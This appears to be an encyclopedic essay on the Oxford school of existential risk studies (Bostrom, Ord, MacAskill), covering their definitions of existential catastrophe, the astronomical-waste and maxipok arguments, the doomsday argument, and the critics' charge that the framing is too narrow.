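# The Oxford school of existential risk studies: Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and the charge that their framing is too narrow

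## Who the Oxford school were and what is meant by calling them narrow

Existential risk studies is the academic field that deals with human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation and losses on a similar scale. Its researchers ask how such catastrophes could happen, how likely they are, how bad they would be and how to prevent them. The dangers they discuss include asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence.

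Worry about the end of humanity is much older than the field of existential risk studies. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the subject up to 2020, traces it from early nineteenth-century novels to the atomic scientists of the 1940s and the astronomer Carl Sagan's warnings about nuclear winter in 1983. The book dates the field itself to "Existential Risks", a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Earlier writers had mostly taken up one danger at a time and thought about the people it would kill. Bostrom considered all the dangers together and asked which of them would deprive humanity of its future, whether by extinction or by some permanent loss of what it might have become.

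Over the next twenty years Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, all philosophers at Oxford, turned that question into a research programme with institutes, popular books and a following well outside the universities. "Oxford school" is a convenient name, though not one they used themselves, for the three of them, their Oxford colleagues and their philosophy-based work on existential risk. Their critics, several of them at Cambridge and one at Bostrom's own institute, say the approach is too narrow. Different critics mean different things by "narrow", and some of the confusion in the dispute comes from failing to ask which meaning is intended.

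### The people and their institutes

Bostrom is a Swede with postgraduate training in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025), a journalist's book about people who work on catastrophic risks, he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and was a postdoc in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy by 2003. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute with money from the entrepreneur and futurist James Martin. Its small staff at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, but also on catastrophic risks. Bostrom co-edited the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, and by the early 2010s he was spending more and more of his time on artificial intelligence, the subject of his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*.

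Ord came to the subject through charity. An Australian, he studied philosophy and computer science at Melbourne, according to Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020), before moving to Oxford. There he read Peter Singer's argument that if you would ruin your coat to pull a drowning child from a pond, you should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord took this literally and pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he met a like-minded graduate student, Will Crouch, who took the name MacAskill when he married in 2013. They talked for five hours in a graveyard and went on to found Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to charities they believe to be effective. The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount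 of money or effort, grew largely out of that organisation.

Ord was also one of Bostrom's early hires, so he belonged to both groups, and in March 2020 he published *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk for general readers. MacAskill worked at the Global Priorities Institute, which the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves had set up in 2018 to study how to do the most good, using philosophy and economics. He published his own book for the public, *What We Owe the Future*, in 2022. Much of the criticism came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had existed at Cambridge since 2012 and had ecologists, lawyers and a cosmologist among its researchers.

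Both Oxford institutes have closed, the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years and a long quarrel with the philosophy faculty, and the Global Priorities Institute at the end of July 2025. By then Ord and MacAskill were both working at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford with no tie to the university, and Bostrom had left academia.

### The ideas they worked with

The dispute turns on a handful of ideas that people outside philosophy seldom meet together.

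Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who will ever live. If one future has ten billion people, each at a well-being of 8 on some scale, and another has twenty billion, each at 5, the sums are 80 billion and 100 billion. A total utilitarian therefore prefers the second future, although everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the first. On this view, extinction is terrible mainly because of the lives that would never begin. Many philosophers, including some utilitarians, reject this reasoning. Beard and Torres quote Jan Narveson, who says utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

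The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. One rule for choosing under uncertainty is to pick the option with the highest expected value. Under this rule, a rescue team that can either save 100 people for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of saving 2,000 should take the chance, since its expected value is 200 lives. The rule seems reasonable at this scale, but it also ranks a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion people above saving half a million for certain, because that chance has an expected value of a million lives. Anyone who applies the rule without limit and thinks the future could hold a vast number of people will soon conclude that small reductions in the risk of extinction outweigh almost anything else.

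Transhumanists hold that humans should be free to use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Most people would welcome a cure for a disease of old age, but a transhumanist would also welcome a treatment that ended ageing altogether, and perhaps a later one that made us far cleverer than any human has been. Beings changed that much are called posthumans. Transhumanism doesn't require total utilitarianism, because someone can want a much longer life without caring how many people there are.

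Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism adds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions we face today. Suppose a health minister can either treat more patients this year or pay for a laboratory that would slightly lower the chance of a pandemic killing everyone. A longtermist would give heavy weight to the laboratory's effect on later centuries, and a strong longtermist would expect that effect to decide the choice if it is one of those most important decisions.

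An existential risk differs from other very large risks in that humanity could not recover from the catastrophe. Suppose a pandemic killed 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and the survivors rebuilt within a century. That would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would recover. The risk of it is a *global catastrophic risk*, for which the death of a tenth of the world's population is a common threshold, though definitions vary a good deal. If a world government permanently froze all thought and invention without killing many people, that could well be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's account, because his definition includes the loss of humanity's "potential".

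### Two maps of the field

Beard and Torres sort the field's history into three waves, by the definitions, values, classifications and methods that researchers used. The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Its members thought about risk in terms of what a technologically advanced, posthuman civilisation might achieve, and they traced each danger from its cause to the catastrophe, hoping to find a point where it could be stopped. They also favoured arguments from very little data. In the "doomsday argument", which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length, you treat yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion people have lived so far. If the final total were 200 billion, your position in the order of births would be unremarkable, but if it were 100 trillion, you would be among the first thousandth. Proponents conclude that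 the smaller total deserves more credence than we usually give it. Beard and Torres remark that outsiders tend to be sceptical.

Effective altruists joined the field in large numbers after 2009. They wanted to do as much good as possible, and reasoned that if most people who will ever live will live in the future, most of the good to be done is there too. They had no prior commitment to transhumanism. They chose among causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable each was, so they could end up prioritizing a risk that was not the most likely. For instance, they judged that few people were working on the control of advanced AI and that extra effort would go far. Many of them preferred explicit probabilities to the doomsday argument. They drew these probabilities from expert surveys, simple models or just an author's best guess, and revised them as evidence came in. Beard and Torres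 estimate that by about 2020 a large portion of the field's scholars, perhaps a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

The most recent wave is systemic and pluralist. Researchers from disaster studies, earth science and public policy brought the habit of studying the *hazard* (the thing that could do harm) together with *vulnerability* (what makes a society easy to harm) and *exposure* (who and what is in harm's way). Their ethical views differ, and many have no interest in maximising future value.

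Beard and Torres say that the waves are not "cohesive social groups or schools of thought", that many scholars have moved between them without feeling any great change of mind, and that later waves did not replace earlier ones. Their own examples support this. Their section on the systemic wave discusses a classification of civilisation's vulnerabilities by Bostrom himself (though they complain that he still thinks in terms of hazards) and a scheme for layered defences against extinction that two of his Oxford colleagues, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Anders Sandberg, helped write. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the Cambridge centre's best-known systems paper, had been on the senior staff of Bostrom's institute.

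In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) instead describe a single "techno-utopian approach", which they say founded the field and still dominates it. In their view, it rests on a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. According to this approach, a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, particularly in posthuman lives. Losing that future would be an existential catastrophe, so we have an overwhelming duty to prevent the loss, by exceptional measures if necessary.

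Cremer and Kemp also caution that the approach they describe is an "ideal type", a deliberately pure version of something that varies in practice. They compare it to capitalism, which we can discuss in general although no two capitalist countries are alike. Not every publication they place under the heading supports every element, and they accept that their objections apply to a given work only through the elements it relies on. This is fair, but it means the reader has to check, author by author, which elements those are.

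Cremer and Kemp offer citation counts as evidence of the school's dominance. In May 2021 Google Scholar showed 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined, against 24 for a 2018 paper in which Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues proposed thinking in terms of vulnerability and exposure. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. One of Bostrom's papers had a sixteen-year head start. The gap is still very wide, and in 2021 nobody seriously disputed that his definitions were standard.

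The two accounts disagree most about Ord and MacAskill. Beard and Torres put effective altruism in a separate wave because its members need not be transhumanists. Cremer and Kemp list *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future* alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as books that show the influence of the techno-utopian approach. If Beard and Torres are right, an objection to transhumanism may count heavily against Bostrom but hardly at all against Ord and MacAskill. If Cremer and Kemp are right, the objection applies to all three, because the later books still envision an immense technological future even where they no longer use the transhumanist label.

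Nearly all of this history comes from people who have a side in the argument. Beard and Torres place themselves in the systemic wave and thank the reading group at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for its comments. Ough calls Torres a longtermist turned critic. Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they wrote their paper. On the other side, Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, wrote the institute's official retrospective. Ough is a friendly outsider whose chapter Bostrom hosts on his own website. The writers agree on the main dates, give or take a year, but their descriptive words ("wave", "techno-utopian") already carry a judgement.

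### Whether there was a school

Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill certainly belonged to a network. Bostrom hired Ord, and Ord and MacAskill founded a charity together and wrote *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) with Krister Bykvist. Greaves and MacAskill refer to Bostrom's work in their defence of strong longtermism. For its last few years, the Future of Humanity Institute shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

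A common doctrine is harder to find. Bostrom started from the promise of new technology and came to its dangers, whereas Ord and MacAskill started from poverty and disease and came to the far future by asking where a donation or a career would do the most good. The institute also drew on more than philosophy. REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study for Britain's national assessment of university research, says that one of its founding aims was to apply several disciplines to these questions, and Ough reports that it came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The Cambridge centre differs from it less than the quarrel might suggest. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* describes the work there as highly interdisciplinary and as drawing heavily on philosophy.

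So "Oxford school" refers only to a real group of colleagues who share a set of arguments. A sentence Bostrom wrote in 2002 does not commit MacAskill to the same view twenty years later.

### Three kinds of narrowness

Critics who call this work narrow may mean that its *values* are narrow, because the case for putting existential risk first depends on moral views that few people hold. Beard and Torres make this complaint about the transhumanist wave. They say that if the field aims to create as many future people as physics allows, most people will think it absurd because they do not share that aim. The way to test the complaint is to see how much of the case remains without total utilitarianism and transhumanism, and Ord and MacAskill think a great deal does.

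Other critics mean that the *method* is narrow. They object to studying disasters hazard by hazard, or to relying on philosophy and decision theory where specialists in other disciplines know more. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods's *Calamity Theory* (2021), makes a version of this charge. Bostrom had complained that scholars published far more on dung beetles than on human extinction. Schuster and Woods reply that he was searching under his own selective terms. In JSTOR, a database mainly of work in the humanities and social sciences, they found 66,809 results for "human extinction" and 43,926 for "genocide", but little more than a hundred for "existential risk". The first figure probably makes their case look stronger than it is, because it is almost exactly half the number they report for "extinction" alone, which suggests that the search caught articles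 containing both words anywhere, in any sense. The figure for genocide is harder to dismiss, and by their account existential risk scholars have largely ignored that literature.

The charge of narrowness is also made about the people who do the work and those who fund it. Beard and Torres describe a community that is overwhelmingly white, male, able-bodied and English-speaking, and concentrated at a few rich universities. They say they partly fit this description themselves, and they give no counts. Their claim is an empirical one about staffing and grants, so moral philosophy cannot settle it.

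These three kinds of narrowness need not occur together. A total utilitarian can build models of interacting systems, and a department with staff from every continent could still study one hazard at a time. Beard and Torres suspect a link between people and values, and cite a reanalysis of 40 studies in which men preferred utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas more than women did. That is weak evidence for predicting researchers' values, since people who choose to work on human extinction are unlikely to be average men or women. A better reason to care who works in the field is that people decide which questions to work on before they argue about the answers. But an argument about expected value does not become unsound because the people who accept it are alike, and someone who wants to reject it will have to find the false premise.

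## Bostrom's case: the loss of humanity's potential

Bostrom thinks that if a war killed everyone, the deaths would be the smaller part of the loss, though they are what most people would mention. The larger part would be everything humanity would otherwise have gone on to do, and all the people who would otherwise have lived. He was not the first to think this, but in papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013 he drew many more conclusions from it than anyone had before.

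### Sidgwick, Parfit and Leslie

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that the end of humanity would be, for a utilitarian, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Beard and Torres credit him as the first to conclude that utilitarians should want more people, as long as the extra people have lives worth living. On this view, called total utilitarianism, ending the species would destroy more happiness than any other crime could.

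For most of Western history, hardly anyone could have had this thought, because hardly anyone believed that value could disappear from the universe. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, Moynihan, a historian, cites Aristotle, who supposed that people had developed every art and science, lost it and developed it again, infinitely often, and Kant, who was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. Someone who believes either can regard the end of humanity as a misfortune for humans, but not as the end of everything that matters.

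Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage Bostrom quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With a population of five billion, about the world's total at the time, the first war kills 4.95 billion people and the second kills 50 million more. If we count only the dead, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. Parfit says most people think the first step is the greater one, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

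His reason is that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If we compress that possible history into a day, the time from the first cities to the present takes up less than a second. That history could continue after the first war but not after the second.

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors rebuild. Suppose instead that the 50 million never get beyond subsistence farming, and that their descendants live the same way until the sun makes the planet too hot. The first war would then have cost nearly as much as the second, although it left people alive. Bostrom's definition covers this case, and in covering it he went beyond the study of extinction. (He also knew Parfit at close quarters. According to Ough, he lodged in Parfit's house in the mid-2000s, where he had the master bedroom and Parfit slept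 in "a little cubby hole".)

The third forerunner is the philosopher John Leslie, whose 1996 book *The End of the World* covers the science and ethics of human extinction. According to Beard and Torres, Leslie examined disasters cause by cause, as Bostrom later did. Bostrom cites the book repeatedly in his 2002 paper and thanks Leslie for his comments.

### Four ways to lose the future

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, begins by sorting risks according to how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is a personal risk that you can get over, and a fatal crash is one that you can't. On the scale of a country, he contrasts a recession with a genocide. At the global level he places the thinning of the ozone layer among the risks we could endure, and calls the ones we could not endure existential. (The school's founding paper did not come out of Oxford. The university's archive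 record for Bostrom's article places him at Yale when it appeared.)

Bostrom's category of risks that we could not endure covers more than death. For a single person, his examples include severe brain damage and a life sentence in prison, because someone can survive either and still lose most of the life they hoped for. He applies the same idea to the species, defining an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

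Because of the word "permanently", Bostrom's definition excludes a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, though he says either would be extremely horrible. He calls even the worst disasters so far tragic for the people they strike, but "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In his view, neither the Black Death nor the world wars changed the long-term fate of the species.

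He then divides existential risks into four classes. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. He lists possible bangs roughly from what he considers the most probable to the least, and parts of the list are now dated. The first is the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, with tiny self-replicating robots eating the biosphere. The second is nuclear war, and the third is that we are living in a computer simulation and someone turns it off. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, and runaway global warming is last.

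In a *crunch*, people survive but can never become posthuman. They may have used up the easily mined coal and oil that a second industrial civilisation would need, or a world government with excellent surveillance may have permanently stopped progress. In a *shriek*, a posthuman world arises but achieves only a small fraction of what was possible. Bostrom imagines that the first person whose mind is copied into a computer keeps making herself cleverer, takes control of everything and arranges the world to suit herself.

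In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation begins well but gradually loses whatever made it worth having. Bostrom's main example is competition among minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Some of these minds spend part of their resources on what he calls hobbies, unproductive activities such as play that we happen to value. Others spend everything on growth. Unless someone restrains the minds that spend everything on growth, they will displace those with hobbies, and eventually there may be nobody left who enjoys anything.

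Three of these four classes mention posthumanity in their definitions, so transhumanism was part of the concept in 2002. A civilisation of ordinary humans who lived contentedly for a billion years but never found a way to become posthuman would have suffered a crunch. Bostrom accepts this, and says that under his definition of existential risk, a failure to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster.

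Bostrom even considers a stronger version. If a desirable posthuman world must include most of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be a disaster of this kind, because almost all of us would die before it was complete. He says that this "if" is a loaded one and does not pursue the point.

### Technological maturity

In 2013 Bostrom rewrote the classes without the word "posthuman". He now defined existential risks as those that threaten either *premature* extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for *desirable* development. His new standard was technological maturity, meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

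Humanity can fail in four ways by this standard. It can go extinct before it reaches maturity. It can survive without ever reaching maturity, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or rises and falls until the species dies out. It can reach maturity in a dismally flawed way that nobody can correct. His example is machines that replace us and run a rich and capable civilisation but have no consciousness, so nobody benefits from the wealth. Finally, it can reach maturity in good condition and be ruined later, perhaps by hostile aliens. Bostrom doesn't think we need to worry about later ruin in practice, since all we can do about it now is reach maturity in good condition.

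Transhumanism is less conspicuous here but still present. A technologically mature civilisation could redesign human biology, build conscious artificial minds and send self-copying probes to other stars. Bostrom requires only that it could do these things quickly if it chose, not that it does them. But he also says that permanently closing off every such transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. He regards extinction and stagnation as purely descriptive terms, but grants that one needs a theory of value to say whether a future is flawed. Some critics think he needs one to identify stagnation too.

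Because Bostrom defines existential catastrophe by lost potential rather than extinction, his definition includes catastrophes in which nobody has to die, such as a worldwide tyranny that never falls, and excludes some extinctions. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if *Homo sapiens* disappeared because our descendants had turned themselves into something better, humanity's potential would not necessarily be lost. If those descendants made good use of the universe for as long as physics allowed and then died with the last stars, he would count that as an existential success.

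The most important consequence for policy is that we can't make ourselves safe by halting technological development. Bostrom would regard a permanent ban on every dangerous technology as one of the catastrophes to avoid if it meant that humanity never reached maturity, though someone who feared only extinction could sensibly propose one. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which was stable on the launch pad and would be stable in space, but will eventually crash if it hovers to save fuel. So he wants a sustainable *trajectory* rather than a sustainable state. He adds that the shortest route to maturity may not be the safest, because some discovery might give small groups the power to destroy civilisation before we had any defence against it (he later developed this worry into the "vulnerable world hypothesis").

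One of Bostrom's arguments for protecting humanity's potential does not depend on any particular view of a good future. He argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should want our descendants to have more wisdom than we have and as many options as possible. An existential catastrophe would deprive them of both. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity whatever future it asks for. Even if we all agreed on the wish, we might choose a future that seemed wonderful but turned out to be dismal.

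Bostrom also looks for support outside utilitarianism. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees human history as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. A catastrophe that ended or crippled the project would be bad for that reason. Others may feel that we hold civilisation in trust from our ancestors. Bostrom says many moral views agree that existential catastrophe is bad, but that they may differ substantially about *how* bad it is and how much priority we should give to preventing it. His case for giving prevention very high priority therefore depends on the arithmetic.

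### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, works out how many people the future might hold. He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which our own belongs, and takes it to have about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by thirteen zeros, or ten trillion). If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, which is somewhat more than the present population of the Earth, the supercluster could hold

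10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people.

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10²³ possible lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

The second estimate is much larger because it counts simulated minds instead of biological people. Bostrom uses a speculative figure of 10⁴² operations a second for the computing power an advanced civilisation could draw from one star, and he estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁷. If a simulated mind can have experiences like ours, each star could power 10²⁵ of them at once, and 10¹³ stars could power 10³⁸. He doesn't claim that either estimate is precise and says it matters only that both are huge.

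Bostrom thinks a utilitarian should not drop everything else to speed up technology, even if every second of delay means ten trillion fewer lives, because a catastrophe would take away nearly all of the future and a delay only a little of it.

Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that a settled universe would last a billion years and that each of those years would be equally valuable. A delay of ten million years costs one per cent of the total. An increase of one percentage point in the chance that the universe gets settled at all gains one per cent of the total. The two are equal. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom can say that a one-point reduction in existential risk is worth a delay of *over* ten million years. But no policy we could adopt would delay anything by ten million years. A realistic delay is more like a decade, and on the same assumptions a decade is worth only a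 millionth of a percentage point of risk. So total utilitarians should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. (The "waste" in Bostrom's title is the cost of delay. Later writers often use the phrase for the cost of extinction or failed expansion instead, according to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*.)

This fits a policy he had proposed in 2002 under the name "differential technological development". Since he doubted that governments could permanently stop a profitable technology, he suggested that they influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. Vaccines, for instance, would come before the means to design new plagues.

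Bostrom's conclusion that safety comes first depends on two assumptions. One is that the value of lives adds up, so a happy life doesn't count for less because many others exist. The other is that it doesn't matter when a life takes place. He says the conclusion still holds if we relax both somewhat. It changes if we care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway, a view the 2003 paper also discusses. On that view, the loss from sudden extinction would be about 40 years of life for each of some six billion people. Bostrom calls this a large disaster, but of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease, and says there would be no easy answer about which to work on.

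He then tries to show that the stakes could still be astronomical for people alive today. There may be, say, a one per cent chance that medicine advances fast enough for some of them to share in the settlement of the stars, and their lives might last for billions of years. If longer lives and greater mental powers don't bring sharply diminishing returns, even that chance is worth an enormous amount to them. But people who reason this way have a strong motive to hurry, since they have to live long enough to benefit. They must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the near certainty of dying of old age. The total utilitarian's clear preference for safety therefore depends on giving full weight to people who may never exist.

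### Maxipok and the sum of 2013

Bostrom turned the argument into a rule of thumb he called *maxipok*, which he first stated in 2002 and repeated in 2013. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Suppose a government has two plans for introducing a dangerous technology. The first gives a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and makes the next century rich. The second gives a 91 per cent chance but leaves the century poorer. Under maxipok the government should pick the second plan. The rule is easy to use because nobody has to work out how much the extra wealth would be worth, but it is a good approximation only when the differences among OK outcomes are small compared with the gap between any of them and a catastrophe.

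Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some small risk of annihilation remains whatever we do, so the worst case is always that the world ends tomorrow, and under maximin we should simply enjoy ourselves now. Bostrom also did not intend maxipok to cover all of morality. He says it is for people who want to benefit humankind in general and have to decide where to start.

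To show how strong the case for the rule is, Bostrom (2013) multiplies the size of the future by a very small reduction in risk. He begins by assuming that people never leave the Earth. A population of a billion lasting a billion years makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then has an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, which Bostrom gives as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

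His larger estimate covers all the space our descendants could reach and assumes their minds run on computers. He puts the total at no less than 10⁵⁴ *subjective life-years*, or years as the simulated people experience them. We can check this roughly from his notes, which imply about 10¹⁹ stars, each supplying 10⁴² operations a second for five billion years. That makes roughly 10⁷⁸ operations. Dividing by 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain and converting the seconds to years gives about 5 × 10⁵³ life-years, so his total is about right on his assumptions. He also gives the equivalent in computer operations as 10⁷¹, which is far too low. You get that number by multiplying 10⁵⁴ years by 10¹⁷ operations a second without converting the years to seconds.

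The main sum then goes as follows:

- 10⁵⁴ life-years ÷ 100 years per life = 10⁵² lives.
- 10⁵² lives × a 1 per cent chance that the estimate is right = 10⁵⁰ lives.
- A billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰.
- 10⁵⁰ lives × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom gives a different answer. He says this tiny reduction in risk is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰ lives. His own premises give a result ten billion times larger. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because it understates his case and both numbers far exceed the Earth's population. But calculations of this kind can easily hide an error of this size, even though a factor of ten billion is greater than the number of people alive.

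From this calculation, he suggests that "one might" argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. He also thinks that the most important result of saving a billion lives would almost certainly be its indirect effect, good or bad, on the chance of an existential catastrophe. In a note, he warns that infinite values and extremely small chances raise unsolved problems, and critics have concentrated on the small chances.

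### The doomsday argument and the use of indirect evidence

However large the future might be, we also need to estimate how likely we are to lose it, and we have no record of how often species like ours have destroyed themselves. In 2002 Bostrom described two ways to make an estimate. The direct way is to list the possible disasters, give each a probability and add them up, which involves a lot of guessing for future technologies. The indirect way is to reason from a few general facts about our situation, such as the fact that we exist. The indirect way attracted philosophers, and much of it is what they call anthropic reasoning, the study of how to allow for the fact that we can only have evidence that someone was in a position to observe.

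The doomsday argument, which Leslie defended, is its most famous product. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom makes it precise using your birth rank, your place in the order of human births, which he puts at about 60 billionth. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 100 trillion, and you find the two equally likely before considering your rank. The chance of drawing your exact rank is one in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, and one in 100 trillion, which is 500 times smaller, if the total is 100 trillion. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, the odds for the smaller total rise from even to 500 to 1, a probability of about 99.8 per cent.

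The answer depends on how likely you thought the smaller total was to begin with. If you had given it only a one per cent chance, the same factor of 500 would raise that to about 83 per cent, which is less dramatic but still alarming for a conclusion that uses no information about weapons or viruses. In *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz complains that the usual formulations, including one by Bostrom that gives the two totals roughly equal prior odds, have so many faults that students seldom reach the interesting question. He thinks that question is what you should believe about your place in the world before you have any evidence about it.

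The standard objection is that the argument leaves out a piece of evidence, namely that you exist. A world with 100 trillion people has 500 times as many places for you to fill as a world with 200 billion, so your existence favours the larger total by 500 to 1. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by 500 to 1, and the two cancel out, leaving the odds you started with. Oddly, though, the same reasoning makes any theory that contains a trillion times more people than its rival a trillion-to-one favourite before any astronomical observations. Another problem is deciding whom to count. If posthumans don't count as people like us, the smaller total may mean only that our descendants became posthuman, which Bostrom would not regard as a catastrophe.

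Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the doomsday argument might be sound in theory but that our situation fails to meet some of its conditions, so he did not accept it as a forecast. He found other indirect arguments more useful. We see no sign of aliens, for example, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely improbable. We may have been lucky enough to pass that step already, but if it lies ahead, something destroys nearly every civilisation that gets as far as ours. Bostrom therefore thinks it would be bad news to find life that had evolved independently on another planet, because that would make the early steps look easier. He also points out that our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because however often disasters sterilise planets like ours, the only people able to consider the question live on planets that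 escaped.

These methods suited a field with almost no data. A philosopher could apply them alone, without a laboratory or much knowledge of any particular hazard, and the conclusions covered all the hazards at once. The methods also left a great deal to judgement. In 2002, after reviewing the direct and indirect evidence, Bostrom said that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and called this his "subjective opinion". By 2013 he had moved most of the anthropic reasoning into the notes, and said that people who had looked into the matter typically put the risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent. Among other figures, he cited an informal poll that he and Sandberg had published, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. He added that the respondents were not necessarily representative of experts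 in general.

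## Ord's and MacAskill's case: a wider moral basis and the long-term future

Someone who doubts that creating extra happy people is good can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still not feel obliged to act on it. Ord and MacAskill wanted to convince such people too. Ord collected other moral reasons for protecting humanity's future. MacAskill and Greaves examined how well Bostrom's reasoning holds under moral theories other than total utilitarianism, and MacAskill has since moved somewhat away from Bostrom's conclusion.

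### Catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Ord's first contribution was a new definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start with the simplest definition, which says that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They imagine a tyranny that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any revolt. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The simple definition counts the eruption as the catastrophe, although the regime had already done most of the damage. Bostrom's definition handles this case better because it counts the takeover, when humanity permanently lost its potential, as the catastrophe.

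They then change the example so that people have a slight chance of escaping the tyranny. Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. If we say it isn't, we leave out the kind of event the concept was meant to cover, but if we say it is, we have to take that back should people eventually escape, because the loss wasn't permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's solution is to call any event an existential catastrophe if it destroys "a large fraction of expected value". Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the tyranny is worth nothing and the chance of escape is 5 per cent. The takeover reduces the expected value of the future from 100 to 5. If the regime later closes the last route of escape, expected value falls from 5 to 0. Both events are existential catastrophes, because each destroys most of the expected value that existed just before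 it. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential *eucatastrophe*, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. They suggest that the origin of life was probably one, and they call the chance of such an event "existential hope".

Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe no longer has to be permanent, but we need probabilities to say whether one has happened. They say they mean objective probabilities, but they don't explain how anyone would find them.

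Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers what follows if an existential catastrophe is any event that actually brings about an enormous loss of value. Helping somebody across the road causes small delays, which affect who meets whom and which children are born, so it could lead, a century later, to the birth of a permanent world dictator. The kind act would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange", but a definition in terms of expected value avoids it, because nobody could have predicted the result. She also suggests that, on the best understanding of "potential", a definition by lost potential is equivalent to one by lost expected value. If so, Bostrom's wording and the 2015 wording are closer than they look.

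### The moral argument of *The Precipice*

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) returns to the word "potential", defining existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". By potential he means all the futures still open to us, including those that depend on things nobody has yet invented. A catastrophe can destroy this potential by causing our extinction, by permanently collapsing civilisation, or by locking us into a "failed world with no way back". The definition has no equivalent of Bostrom's technological maturity, and a reader can accept it without any opinion about posthumans.

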